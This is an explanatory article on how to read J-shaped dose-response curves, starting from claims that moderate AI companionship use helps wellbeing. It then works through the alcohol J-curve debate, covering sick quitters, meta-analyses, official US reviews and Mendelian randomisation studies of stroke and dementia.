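# How to interpret J-shaped links between AI use and wellbeing

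## What a J-shaped curve is and what it seems to say

AI companionship is the use of an AI system for friendship, romance, emotional support or company. Some people use products built for this, such as Replika, and others use general assistants such as ChatGPT. A common view is that a little AI companionship is good for people and a lot is bad. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of companion users, summarizes earlier research in similar terms. A companion that always answers and leaves its user feeling heard can ease loneliness in the moment, but heavy and emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people who already have little human support. Stanford (2026) quotes a researcher who calls AI companionship a "social snack", a short-term fix that lacks what people need for long-term emotional health.

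Some versions of the claim depend on the amount of use. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, talking to a chatbot by voice was associated with less loneliness and dependence than typing to it at low to moderate use, but this advantage shrank at high use. *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Weng, Mi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar pattern for AI and wellbeing, but it is about how many decisions people hand over to AI, not companionship.

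A claim of this kind describes a J-shaped curve on a graph. Epidemiologists have argued about such curves for decades, especially about alcohol, because in many studies moderate drinkers look healthier than both heavy drinkers and people who don't drink. Whether moderate use of AI for companionship benefits anyone depends on what produces the curve.

### The shapes

A dose-response curve plots the dose on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. The dose is how much of something a person gets, such as minutes of chatbot use or grams of alcohol a day. In the simplest case the curve is monotonic, which means the outcome moves in only one direction as the dose rises. For example, the risk of lung cancer rises with the amount a person smokes.

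In a U-shaped curve, harm is high at both ends and lowest in the middle. A J-shaped curve is a lopsided U, in which harm is lowest at moderate use, somewhat higher at no use and highest at heavy use. Researchers call the lowest point the nadir. Shah, Thabane and Gerstein (2022), in *Are U‐shaped relationships between risk factors and outcomes artifactual?*, list many U- and J-shaped curves reported in medicine, including those linking blood pressure, body mass index, salt and vitamin D to death.

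An inverted U is the same curve upside down, with the best outcome in the middle. *Understanding Training Load as Exposure and Dose* describes a familiar case from sport, where performance improves as an athlete trains more, up to a maximum, and then gets worse as overtraining sets in.

A J and an inverted U can come from identical data. The figures below are invented.

| Companionship use | Loneliness (0 to 100) | Wellbeing (100 minus loneliness) |
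|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 |
| Moderate | 30 | 70 |
| Heavy | 60 | 40 |
| Shape on a graph | J | J upside down |

The loneliness scores dip and then climb well past where they started, forming a J. The same people's wellbeing scores rise and then fall. Most writers would call this second pattern an inverted U, even though one side drops further than the other. So a J in a paper on loneliness may be fully consistent with an inverted U in a paper on wellbeing, and a reader has to check the label on the vertical axis before deciding whether the two conflict.

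Researchers who study young people and screens call the upside-down version the "Goldilocks hypothesis". According to *Types of Adolescent Screen Use and Positive Wellbeing*, the reasoning is that very little screen time may be a sign of deprivation, a great deal may be a sign of obsessive use, and some amount in between may be just right. *The mediating role of social media disorder* suggests that too little social media use may keep teenagers from forming and maintaining friendships, while too much may crowd out exercise, schoolwork and meeting people in person.

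The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that similar U-shaped curves are common for nutrients, because both deficiency and excess tend to do harm. The parallel with AI companionship is weaker at the low end of use, since nobody needs a chatbot the way everybody needs iron. But people do need company, and a chatbot may supply some of it to those who have little.

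Each arm of a J-shaped curve needs its own evidence. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites an argument by the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland that the dose may cause some parts of such a curve while confounding alone produces others. Heavy use of AI for companionship could therefore harm people even if moderate use doesn't help them. The claim that moderate use helps depends entirely on the left arm, which runs from no use to moderate use, so evidence about heavy users doesn't support it.

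### Two questions in one curve

A curve drawn from a survey compares the wellbeing of people who use AI different amounts. Most readers want to know how the same person's wellbeing would change if they used AI more or less, and that question can have a different answer.

Let Y(d) be the outcome, such as a wellbeing score after three months, that a person would have at dose d, measured in minutes of chatbot use per day. For an imaginary user, Ana, Y(0) is her score if she never uses the chatbot, Y(20) is her score at 20 minutes a day, and Y(120) is her score at two hours a day. All three scores are for Ana over the same three months. The effect on her of 20 minutes a day, compared with none, is Y(20) − Y(0).

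Nobody can observe that difference, because Ana lives through the three months once, at one dose, and her scores at the other doses stay unknown. *Introduction to causal inference* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, citing Holland (1986), and treats it as a problem of missing data.

Averages offer a way round it. The UC Davis course notes on the subject use a made-up family of 20, headed by Zeus, for whom both outcomes happen to be known. Ten of the 20 would die if everyone had a heart transplant, and ten would die if nobody had one. The average effect of the transplant is therefore zero, even if it would save one relative and kill another. In the real world no one has such a table, but researchers can sometimes estimate the two averages. In this notation, "moderate use benefits people" means:

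average Y(moderate) > average Y(none)

Both averages are taken over the same people, and a higher Y means higher wellbeing. If Y is loneliness, the sign turns round.

A survey compares something else. It sets the scores of people who chose moderate use against the scores of other people who chose none. The gap between the two groups has two parts:

- the effect of moderate use on the moderate users, which is their average Y(moderate) minus their average Y(none)
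- a head start, which is the moderate users' average Y(none) minus the non-users' average Y(none)

The head start is how much better off moderate users would have been than non-users if none of them had ever used a chatbot. In the invented table, moderate users score ten points higher on wellbeing than non-users. That gap could be entirely an effect of moderate use or entirely a head start. Moderate use could even lower users' wellbeing by five points, if the head start were 15. The curve looks the same in every case, which is why Hernán and Robins (2020) separate causation from association in the opening chapter of *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook.

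The notation also specifies the outcome, its timing and the person, all of which "a little is good for you" leaves vague. A snack can lift someone's mood this evening and do nothing for their loneliness next year, so the curves for mood and loneliness may have different shapes. Curves can also differ between people. Suppose that Ana gains from 20 minutes a day and neither gains nor loses from going up to two hours. Her neighbour Ben notices no difference at 20 minutes, but at two hours he loses sleep and stops seeing his friends. Their average is an inverted U, with a benefit at moderate use and harm at heavy use. Neither of them has that curve, since a time limit wouldn't help Ana and Ben gains nothing from moderate use.

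### Where a head start comes from

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both use and wellbeing, creating or distorting the link between them. For example, children with bigger feet read better because older children have both bigger feet and more schooling. Similarly, a steady job and a busy household might leave a person only a few minutes a day for an AI companion, and might also make that person happier. Such people would be in the moderate-use group and would raise its average wellbeing even if the AI companion had no effect.

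In reverse causation, wellbeing changes how much people use the product. For example, people who take cough syrup cough more than people who don't, because they take it when they have a cough. Loneliness may similarly lead people to spend hours at a time on a companion app. Stanford also describes a possible vicious circle in which people with small social networks are drawn to intense use, which further reduces their contact with others and makes them lonelier. If that is right, causation runs in both directions, and a survey taken on a single day cannot show how much each contributes to the link.

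Selection bias is distortion caused by who enters a study, who stays in it or whom the researchers place in a comparison group. If you ask people at a gym whether exercise is bad for the knees, you will miss those who quit because of their knees. A survey on a fan forum for a companion app has the same problem, because most people who tried the app and disliked it have left.

The alcohol researchers who write in The Conversation use "selection biases" more broadly than the definition above, for a family of problems that includes some defined here as confounding or reverse causation. They compare the result to a race in which a runner in light running shoes beats one in heavy boots, which doesn't prove that the winner is more talented.

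### What random assignment does

The cleanest way to remove a head start is to assign doses at random instead of letting people choose them. In UC Davis' *Chapter 2*, Zeus flips a fair coin for each of his 20 relatives to decide who gets a heart transplant. A trial of AI companionship could do the same, assigning 20 minutes a day for heads and none for tails.

A coin flip assigns people to groups regardless of their traits, so people who are busy, shy, in steady jobs or from supportive families end up in both groups in about equal proportions. The same is true of traits the researchers never thought to measure, which is why random assignment deals with confounding. It also rules out reverse causation, because the coin is flipped before the outcome occurs, so later loneliness can't affect who is in which group. Apart from chance, the two groups have the same average Y(none), so the head start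 is about zero and the remaining gap is an effect. Such groups are called "exchangeable", meaning that if the coin had fallen the other way for everyone, the comparison would have come out the same on average.

In a family of 20, chance could easily put most of the frail relatives in one group, but such an imbalance is much less likely with 2,000 people. Assigning people by coin toss doesn't prevent selection bias from who volunteers or who drops out halfway. It also doesn't control the dose that people actually take. If a trial gives everyone in one group a chatbot and lets them use it as they like, the heavy users in that group have selected themselves, just as they do in a survey.

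When researchers can't randomly assign people to use AI, they try to approximate random assignment by comparing similar people, such as busy users with busy non-users, or lonely users with lonely non-users. This works only if they have measured everything that affects both AI use and wellbeing.

Trials and surveys may also use different scales, with one measuring loneliness with a 20-question form and another with a single rating from 0 to 10. To make results comparable, researchers often state effects in standard deviation (SD) units. The SD measures how widely people are spread around the average. The 12,527 people in the weight analysis by Shah and colleagues had an average weight of 83 kg and an SD of 17 kg, so a diet that lowered the average by 1.7 kg would have an effect of 0.1 SD. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025)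 reports one effect on emotional health of −0.06 SD, which is equivalent to a change of about 1 kg in that group's average weight. A weakness of SD units is that they depend on how varied the group is. In a lighter subgroup of the same patients, with an SD of 14.4 kg, the same 1.7 kg would be an effect of 0.12 SD.

### Why the shape matters

Different curves call for different advice. If harm rises steadily from the first minute, the right advice is "less is better". *Type of screen time moderates effects on outcomes in 4013 children* attributes that assumption to current guidelines on children's screen time. If the curve is a real J, "use it in moderation" is sound. People do draw this advice from surveys. *Positive Effects of Digital Technology Use by Adolescents*, a review, cites a survey of British 15-year-olds and repeats the conclusion that technology in moderation may bring teenagers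 measurable advantages. "Moderate" there meant, for instance, less than 1 hour 57 minutes of smartphone use on a weekday. The alcohol curve still comes up in arguments over national drinking guidelines, as *Interpreting the Evidence on Wine Consumption and Health* shows.

Research on blood pressure shows why it can be a mistake to treat the bottom of a curve as a target. Shah and colleagues note that the bottom of the curve for systolic pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, has ranged from 110 to 169 mm Hg across studies. They add that in trials, treatments that lowered pressure below that point clearly improved outcomes. A doctor who stopped there, believing that anything lower was dangerous, would have left patients at avoidable risk.

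Advising people to use AI companions in moderation implies that heavy users should cut down and that non-users would benefit from starting. If the left arm of the J is an artefact, a lonely person who takes up a chatbot on this advice at best gains nothing for the time and perhaps money they spend. The advice is harmful if even light use does some damage, or if some of the people who start with 20 minutes a day end up at several hours. The right arm can mislead as well. If heavy users are lonely mainly because lonely people use chatbots more, a strict daily limit would leave them as lonely as before and take away something that comforts them.

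## The alcohol J-curve and the trouble with non-drinkers

Researchers have disagreed about the left arm of the alcohol curve since the 1980s. They mostly argue about why non-drinkers don't drink and whether they are a fair group to compare drinkers with.

### Why researchers believed the curve

The evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers ask people about their habits, follow them for years and record who falls ill or dies. *Moderate Alcohol Use and Reduced Mortality Risk* (Fillmore, Stockwell and colleagues, 2007) traces the wide interest in the subject to 1981, when two cohort studies linked moderate drinking to less coronary heart disease (the narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart). Earlier studies had found much the same, and many later ones did too.

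The result was believable not just because it was repeated, but also because most researchers adjusted for known risk factors. In effect, they compared smokers who drank with smokers who did not. *Association Between Daily Alcohol Intake and Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues, 2023) collected 107 cohort studies of drinking and death. About five in six adjusted for smoking, two-thirds for social and economic status, and more than half for body mass index, but only about one in six for diet.

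The apparent benefit of moderate drinking also had a plausible mechanism. Moderate doses of alcohol raise HDL cholesterol, the protective kind, and affect blood clotting. A heart attack usually starts when a clot blocks a narrowed artery, so both changes could prevent some heart attacks. Heavier drinking raises blood pressure, which helps explain why the curve turns up again. Fillmore and colleagues don't dispute these mechanisms, but they point out that a mechanism shows only that a benefit is possible.

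Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues (2016) recall in *Do “Moderate” Drinkers Have Reduced Mortality Risk* that some researchers thought the case strong enough to consider advising abstainers to drink. The curve also affects estimates of global deaths from alcohol. One research group put these at 1.8 million for 2020, a million fewer than its own estimate for 2016. In *Why Do Only Some Cohort Studies Find Health Benefits From Low-Volume Alcohol*, Stockwell, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attribute the drop partly to a new assumption that up to nine drinks a day protect against heart disease.

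### People who stopped because they were ill

In 1988 the epidemiologist A. G. Shaper and two colleagues offered a different explanation, known as the sick-quitter effect. As people age and fall ill, many of them drink less or stop. Surveys then count those who stopped as non-drinkers, and their bad health makes not drinking look dangerous.

Shaper's evidence came from the British Regional Heart Study, which followed 7,735 men aged 40 to 59 from 24 towns. Wannamethee and Shaper, in *Changes in drinking habits in middle-aged British men* (1988), compared the men's answers about drinking at the start with their answers five years later. By then, 70% of the non-drinkers were ex-drinkers. These men had been less healthy than the drinkers from the beginning:

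| Health at the first examination | Lifelong abstainers (204 men) | Drinkers (6,542) | Ex-drinkers (496) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more diagnoses | 7.4% | 9.0% | 14.5% |
| Regular medical treatment | 31.6% | 26.4% | 36.7% |
| Heart disease, by questionnaire | 12.9% | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| Heart disease, by recall of a doctor's diagnosis | 8.2% | 4.6% | 7.0% |

The study also tracked changes in the men's drinking. It included 1,338 moderate or heavy drinkers who began with no heart or related disease and no regular treatment. Of those who stayed well, 9% cut down to occasional drinking or none, compared with 27% of those who acquired two or more diagnoses. Only 34 men acquired two or more diagnoses, but the 53 men who developed heart disease showed the same tendency, with 19% cutting down compared with 10% of the rest. Shaper (1990) described a "downward drift" towards non-drinking as ill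 health accumulates. In Malmö, Sweden, Petersson and colleagues found higher mortality among middle-aged men who reported no drinking, and most of these men abstained because of chronic disease or had a history of alcoholism.

A rough calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose moderate drinking does nothing, so moderate drinkers die at the same rate as lifelong abstainers. Suppose also that 70% of non-drinkers are ex-drinkers, as in Britain, and that ex-drinkers die at 1.22 times the rate of lifelong abstainers, the average that Stockwell and colleagues found in 2016. Non-drinkers as a whole then die at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.22 = 1.15 times the lifelong abstainers' rate. The relative risk for moderate drinkers, which is their death rate divided by the non-drinkers' rate, is therefore 1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.87. The average in the 87 studies that Stockwell and colleagues pooled was 0.86.

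The match is this close partly by luck, because the share of ex-drinkers differs between populations and 22 of the 87 studies had already excluded them from the reference group. But sick quitters alone could produce a dip of about the right size.

Still, the idea lost support for a while. By 1996, the medical literature included a claim that researchers had ruled it out, based on five cohort studies and one study of another type. Fillmore and colleagues reexamined the five cohort studies and found that all of them had counted former or occasional drinkers as abstainers.

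Dropping ex-drinkers from the analysis doesn't fully solve the problem either. If alcohol made some of them ill, leaving them out hides some of the harm from drinking. Zhao and colleagues argue that ex-drinkers should be grouped with drinkers, according to how much they used to drink, but very few studies have tried this. Self-reports are also unreliable. Several studies in developed countries found that most people who said they had never drunk alcohol had done so at some time.

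### The occasional-drinker test

Some studies ask about drinking only in the past week, or the past two or three days, so someone who drinks once a month will probably be counted as an abstainer. Others offer an answer like "never or almost never", which also groups occasional drinkers with abstainers. Fillmore and colleagues sorted 54 studies of drinking and death from all causes, and found only seven that kept both former and occasional drinkers out of the abstainer group. In those seven, light and moderate drinkers died at about the same rate as abstainers.

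Counting occasional drinkers as abstainers may not create a false benefit for moderate drinking. Some occasional drinkers have cut down because of illness, and including them would make the abstainers look worse. But on average, occasional drinkers live longer than abstainers, so including the whole group should make the abstainers look better and the dip in the curve shallower. Stockwell and colleagues themselves found only mixed evidence that this error matters.

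Occasional drinkers are a better test of whether alcohol itself lowers the risk of death. In the 2016 analysis, they drank less than 1.3 g of alcohol a day, or under one drink a week, which hardly anyone thinks is enough to protect the heart. Yet before full adjustment, their risk of death relative to abstainers was 0.84, close to the 0.86 for low-volume drinkers, who had between one drink a week and about two a day. If alcohol were responsible, less than one drink a week would give the whole benefit, and drinking up to two a day would add nothing. It seems more likely that people who drink at all differ from abstainers in other ways that affect their health.

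The dip also disappeared when occasional drinkers were the reference group. Low-volume drinkers then had a relative risk of 1.02, and abstainers had a relative risk of 1.19. *Alcohol Consumption Patterns and Mortality Among Older Adults* (2024), a cohort study of older UK drinkers, likewise found no sign that low-risk drinking lowered mortality, but it found higher mortality, especially from cancer, among low-risk drinkers who were poorer or in worse health.

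The test has weaknesses. Only 15 of the 87 studies gave separate figures for occasional drinkers, and some people who say they drink once a month drink more than that. The result was also less clear in Zhao and colleagues' larger collection, where occasional drinkers had a relative risk of 0.92 before adjustment and low-volume drinkers 0.85, so the extra alcohol could have a small benefit.

### Lifelong abstainers and late recruits

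People who have truly never drunk are unusual in most Western countries, and they are often worse off in ways that have nothing to do with alcohol. Stockwell and colleagues cite an American comparison in which 27 of 30 risk factors for heart disease were more common among abstainers than among moderate drinkers. Moderate drinkers also tend to have higher incomes, better diets and better dental hygiene. Some research suggests that lifelong abstainers have poorer health even before their peers start to drink. In the British table above, they were the group most likely to recall a doctor's diagnosis of heart disease.

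To check whether adjustment has dealt with such differences, researchers can look at outcomes that alcohol could hardly improve. Stockwell and colleagues refer to a list of conditions for which published studies show a J-shaped curve, including deafness, hip fractures, the common cold and cirrhosis of the liver, a disease that drinking causes. In another study, the children of women who drank lightly in pregnancy had fewer developmental problems than the children of abstainers. Nobody proposes that alcohol was the reason, but the finding on heart disease came from the same kind of comparison.

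Age at recruitment matters too. A study that enrols people at 65 misses the heavy drinkers who died at 50, and its non-drinkers include people who quit over the decades because they were ill. Zhao and colleagues found an unadjusted relative risk for low-volume drinkers of 0.79 in cohorts with a median starting age of 56 or more, and 0.88 in younger cohorts. After full adjustment for how the studies were done, both figures were 0.93, so some of the apparent effect of age may come from other weaknesses in the studies.

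Excluding people who are already ill at the start can make drinking look safer than it is, because it also removes drinkers whom alcohol has harmed. In a large European cohort, drinkers had fewer deaths from heart disease only when the researchers left out participants with a history of illness. Among the studies that Stockwell and colleagues compared in 2024, however, those that excluded or adjusted for illness found almost no benefit (0.97), while those that did neither found a clear one (0.84).

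### What the meta-analyses found

The 2016 meta-analysis pooled the results of many studies, covering 3,998,626 people, of whom 367,103 died. The 2023 update added 20 studies, bringing the totals to 4,838,825 people and 425,564 deaths. In both, the researchers treated each published estimate as a data point and adjusted for features of the study it came from, such as who was in the abstainer group, how old the participants were and how long they were followed.

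The International Scientific Forum on Alcohol Research, which Stockwell and colleagues describe as having significant ties to the alcohol industry, objected that poor studies should not have been included in the pool. Stockwell and colleagues took up the objection and in 2024 analysed better and worse studies separately. By their two main criteria, a good study recruited people at a median age of 55 or below and followed them past that age, and it kept former and occasional drinkers out of the abstainer group.

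| Analysis | Studies | Relative risk of death for low-volume drinkers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stockwell and colleagues, 2016, before adjustment | 87 | 0.86 (0.83 to 0.90) |
| The same, after adjustment | 87 | 0.97 (0.88 to 1.07) |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023, before adjustment | 107 | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.88) |
| The same, after adjustment | 107 | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01) |
| Stockwell and colleagues, 2024, neither criterion met | 18 | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) |
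| Younger cohorts | 51 | 0.88 (0.84 to 0.92) |
| Clean abstainer group | 18 | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.95) |
| Both criteria met | 6 | 0.98 (0.87 to 1.11) |

The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. When it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between drinkers and abstainers.

Largely the same team wrote these three papers, and 87 of the 107 studies are the same, so the papers are not three independent confirmations. The team's funding was public, from the US National Institutes of Health for the 2016 paper and, in part, from the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction for the 2024 one. Three of the 2024 authors declare past funding from government alcohol monopolies in Finland, Sweden and Canada, and two declare travel support from a group that campaigns against alcohol use.

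A different team published an umbrella review, which is a review of reviews, in 2024. *The Sick-Quitter Effect* (Sarich, 2024) summarises it. Of 25 systematic reviews on drinking and death, only five had kept former drinkers out of the comparison group. Three of those five still found a J, and two found that risk rose with the amount people drank. Of the other 20, 17 found lower mortality at low levels of drinking. Sarich gives most weight to the only review his team rated at low risk of bias, which found no protection. But that review appears to be Stockwell and colleagues' 2016 review, since the risk estimates and the number of studies without ex-drinkers (22) are the same. The umbrella review therefore shows how common it is to leave former drinkers in the comparison group, but adds little new evidence on whether moderate drinking helps.

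### The case for a real dip

Defenders of the benefit can point to the last three rows of the table. The relative risk is still 0.88 with a clean abstainer group, which addresses Shaper's critique, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The dip disappears only when the analysis is limited to six studies, and their interval of 0.87 to 1.11 is consistent with either a 12% benefit or harm. The 2023 estimate narrowly misses statistical significance even after full adjustment.

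Some of the 2024 results don't fit the critics' account either. If moderate drinkers look healthy because they smoke less and earn more, adjusting for smoking and income should shrink their advantage. Yet the studies that adjusted for smoking found a clear benefit (relative risk 0.86), while those that didn't found none (1.01). The results were nearly the same for adjustment for income and social status. Stockwell and colleagues suggest that drinking may lead people to smoke, in which case adjusting for smoking would hide some of alcohol's harm. They note that six studies of non-smokers gave a relative risk of 1.16, with a wide interval (0.91 to 1.41).

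Evidence from a large American cohort points the other way on that question. *Alcohol consumption and all-cause and cause-specific mortality among US adults* (Tian et al., 2023) used lifelong abstainers as the reference group and found lower mortality among infrequent, light and moderate drinkers. The advantage was larger among people who had never smoked. This is about the strongest evidence that defenders of the J-curve have, since neither sick quitters nor smoking can easily explain it.

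The detailed results give less support to the idea that alcohol is protective. Even infrequent drinkers had an advantage over non-drinkers. Drinkers also died less often of influenza, pneumonia and chronic lung disease, and alcohol's effects on HDL cholesterol and clotting don't obviously explain that. *The relationship between alcohol consumption and health*, a reply to Tian and colleagues, lists differences that remain even with a clean reference group, including social life, income, access to health care and the tendency of people in poor health never to start drinking.

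So the remaining dip is probably small, and ordinary differences between people could produce a dip that size. Even Klatsky, whose research did much to establish the benefit, wrote that a total mortality risk about 10% lower was not large enough to rule out an indirect explanation. More cohort studies of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter, so researchers have turned to gene variants and trials.

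### Two official reviews, two answers

US officials faced this disagreement in the winter of 2024–25, as they prepared new dietary guidelines. Congress had asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the evidence on how moderate drinking relates to eight health outcomes. Lowry (2024) notes in *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* that the Academies' committee was not asked to give dietary advice.

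The committee found that moderate drinkers had a 16% lower risk of death from all causes than people who never drank. *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025), a podcast summary from This Week in Addiction Medicine, reports that they also had 18% fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease, but that women who drank moderately had a 10% higher risk of breast cancer. The committee had "moderate certainty" in the findings on mortality and heart disease, according to Nestle's *The big fight over alcohol recommendations* (2025).

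A month later, the Department of Health and Human Services published *Scientific Findings of the Alcohol Intake & Health Study*, a draft report by another expert group (Shield, Keyes and colleagues, 2025). It put the risk of dying from alcohol at 1 in 1,000 for people who have more than seven drinks a week and 1 in 100 for those who have more than nine, according to CBS News' *More than 1 drink a day raises risk of dying*. The final version, published in a journal in 2026, gives a risk of 1 in 25 at 14 drinks a week and finds no net protection at any level of drinking (The ASCO Post, 2026). Fourteen drinks a week is two a day, which the US guidelines of the time still counted as moderate for men.

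The two groups asked different questions. The National Academies committee compared deaths from all causes in moderate drinkers and people who never drank. If moderate drinkers die less often of pneumonia because they are richer, that comparison counts the difference in favour of alcohol. For each condition with an accepted link to alcohol, Shield and colleagues took the relative risk at a given level of drinking, applied it to American deaths from that condition and added up the results, so a lower rate of pneumonia deaths that has nothing to do with alcohol can't count as a benefit.

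The second method is less likely to be distorted by the general good health of moderate drinkers, but it still has weaknesses. The relative risk for each disease comes largely from observational studies, and the total depends on which diseases are included. The headline figures also measure different things. The 16% lower risk compares groups of people, while 1 in 1,000 is a drinker's estimated lifetime chance of dying from alcohol.

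The current Dietary Guidelines for Americans, published in January 2026, advise drinking less for better health. They dropped the earlier daily limits of two drinks for men and one for women, and don't recommend moderate drinking as a way to live longer.

### Checks for any habit

Researchers can apply most of what they learned from alcohol to any habit that people can take up and give up:

- Ask non-users about their past. People who never started and people who stopped need separate groups, and the study should record why people stopped. An analysis that puts ex-users back at their former dose shows whether leaving them out has flattered the current users.
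- Measure the habit over a long enough period. Studies that asked about at least 30 days of drinking found an average relative risk of 0.99 for low-volume drinkers, against 0.86 for the rest. In a cohort of older Spaniards, the apparent protection vanished when researchers used lifetime drinking in place of recent drinking.
- Compare moderate users with people who hardly use the product at all. If the two groups do equally well, the dose probably isn't what helps.
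- Look for the same curve in an outcome that the habit can't plausibly change. A dip there gives a rough idea of the moderate users' head start.
- Recruit people before the habit has had time to harm them or drive them away, and find out who had already gone by the time the study began.
- Work out whether each adjustment variable is a cause of the habit or a result of it. Adjusting for a result can hide part of the effect.
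- When a dip disappears in the best studies, check the confidence interval. Six studies may find nothing because there is nothing to find, or because six are too few.

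## What genetic studies and trials added to the alcohol dispute

Cohort studies compare people who chose to drink with people who chose not to. Mendelian randomisation instead compares people who inherited different versions of a gene that affects drinking, which they did not choose. The most useful variants for this are common in East Asia, where they make many people flush and feel unwell after a small amount of alcohol.

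### How inheritance can act like a coin toss

The body breaks down alcohol in two steps. One enzyme turns it into acetaldehyde, which causes discomfort when it builds up, and a second enzyme turns the acetaldehyde into acetate, which doesn't. A variant of the gene ALDH2 greatly slows the second step, so carriers can feel ill after drinking very little. A variant of another gene, ADH1B, speeds up the first step and also discourages drinking, but less strongly.

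People inherit two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Millwood, Walters and colleagues (2019), in *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology*, compared how much Chinese men drank according to their copies of two genes, ALDH2 and ADH1B. Men with two ordinary copies of ALDH2 drank an average of 157 g of alcohol a week, or about 11 standard US drinks. Men with one altered copy drank 37 g, and men with two drank 3 g. For ADH1B, the averages in the same order were 157, 106 and 98 g.

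A parent with one ordinary and one altered copy of a gene is equally likely to pass on either. This happens at conception, before the child has an income, a smoking habit or an illness. Heart disease can't change a man's genes, which rules out reverse causation. Sick quitters don't bias the comparison either, because a man who gives up drinking stays in the same genetic group.

Researchers estimate alcohol's effect on a disease by dividing a genetic variant's effect on the disease by its effect on drinking. In China, men with two ordinary copies of ALDH2 had a 19% higher risk of stroke than men with one altered copy, and drank 120 g more alcohol a week. This is roughly 16% more risk per 100 g a week. The full analysis, which used both genes and compared men only within the same area, gave 12%.

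### Three assumptions and how they fail

The first assumption is that the variant affects drinking. In China the effect is large, but people of European descent don't have the ALDH2 variant, and only about 7% carry the ADH1B one, according to *Alcohol and the vasculature*. European studies therefore often combine several variants. If the variants' combined effect on drinking is small, the estimates become imprecise and can be biased.

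The second assumption is that the variant has no link to other causes of the disease. Chance determines which copy of a gene a child inherits from each parent, but these studies compare people from different families. Both altered copies are more common in southern China than in the north, and disease rates also vary by area. In a comparison across the whole country, a regional difference could look like an effect of alcohol, so Millwood and colleagues compared men within each of ten areas.

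The third assumption is that the variant affects the disease only through drinking. This can fail when a gene has several effects, which geneticists call pleiotropy. The study in China allows an unusual check, because only 2% of the women in it drank in most weeks, compared with 33% of the men. If the variants caused strokes other than through drinking, they should do so in women too.

This check would miss a variant that changes what a given amount of alcohol does to the body, because women who don't drink would never show that effect. The ADH1B variant may be an example. Its effect on men's drinking was less than half that of the ALDH2 variant, yet its effect on stroke was about the same. Millwood and colleagues suggest that, if this isn't chance, carriers also clear alcohol from the blood faster, so each drink exposes them to less of it.

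### Strokes and heart attacks

The Chinese study followed 512,715 adults for about ten years and tested the genes of 161,498 of them. Men's self-reported drinking showed the familiar curve. Those who reported about 100 g of alcohol a week, or one to two drinks a day, had fewer strokes and heart attacks than non-drinkers or heavier drinkers.

The researchers then ignored how much each man said he drank and sorted the men into six groups by genes and area. Average drinking in these groups ranged from 4 to 256 g of alcohol a week, and stroke risk rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest, with no dip. The table gives the relative risk for each additional 280 g a week, or about four drinks a day. The women's figures show the effect of the same genes in people who hardly drink.

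| Disease | Male drinkers, by reported intake | All men, by genes | Women, by the same genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke from a blocked artery | 1.28 (1.19 to 1.38) | 1.27 (1.13 to 1.43) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Stroke from bleeding in the brain | 1.59 (1.37 to 1.85) | 1.58 (1.36 to 1.84) | 0.96 (0.82 to 1.12) |
| Heart attack | 1.15 (0.96 to 1.38) | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) |

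The result for heart attacks is much less informative than the results for stroke. The genetic analysis included only 1,696 heart attacks in men and found no clear effect in either direction. *Alcohol consumption and risks of more than 200 diseases in Chinese men* (Im, Wright and colleagues, 2023) later examined 8,408 cases of ischaemic heart disease, a broader category, in the same cohort and again found no clear effect (1.04, interval 0.94 to 1.14).

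In *Association of Habitual Alcohol Intake With Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, Biddinger, Emdin and colleagues (2022) studied 371,463 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. They too found J- and U-shaped links between reported drinking and cardiovascular disease. But light and moderate drinkers also smoked less, weighed less, exercised more and ate more vegetables than abstainers. After the researchers adjusted for six such factors, the lower risks of high blood pressure and coronary artery disease among moderate drinkers were no longer statistically significant.

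In their genetic analysis, each standard deviation of extra drinking raised the odds of high blood pressure by 28% and of coronary artery disease by 38% (interval 10% to 74%). The researchers tested the variants in 34,423 lifelong abstainers to look for pleiotropy, meaning effects that don't come from drinking. Most tests found no sign of it, but the variants were linked to HDL cholesterol in this group. This complicates the analysis because HDL is one of the main ways alcohol might protect the heart.

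The two countries' results may be closer than they look. *Alcohol consumption in relation to cardiovascular diseases and mortality* (van de Luitgaarden, van Oort and colleagues, 2022) reviewed nine genetic studies of cardiovascular disease, six of which found no association. One study that did find an association, in Europeans, used the gene ADH1B and found 11% higher odds of coronary disease in people without the protective variant (interval 4% to 19%). In the Chinese men, the same gene gave almost the same estimate for heart attacks, also 11%, but with a wider interval (−5% to 31%). The null result in China came mainly from another gene, ALDH2.

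### Two curves for dementia

In *Alcohol Use and Risk of Dementia in Diverse Populations*, Topiwala, Levey and colleagues (2026) compared the risk curve based on reported drinking with the one based on genes. They followed 559,559 people in UK Biobank and a study of American veterans, 14,540 of whom developed dementia. The curve based on reported drinking was U-shaped. Compared with people who had fewer than seven drinks a week, non-drinkers had a higher risk of dementia, and people who had more than 40 had a 41% higher risk. In the genetic analysis, risk rose with drinking across the whole range.

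The veterans' records help explain the difference, because many veterans had answered questions about drinking several times. Drinkers cut down over the years, but those who later developed dementia cut down faster. Moderate drinking looked protective (relative risk 0.87) when the researchers used answers from about four years before diagnosis, but not when they used answers from about nine years before. Early dementia seems to reduce drinking, as other illnesses do.

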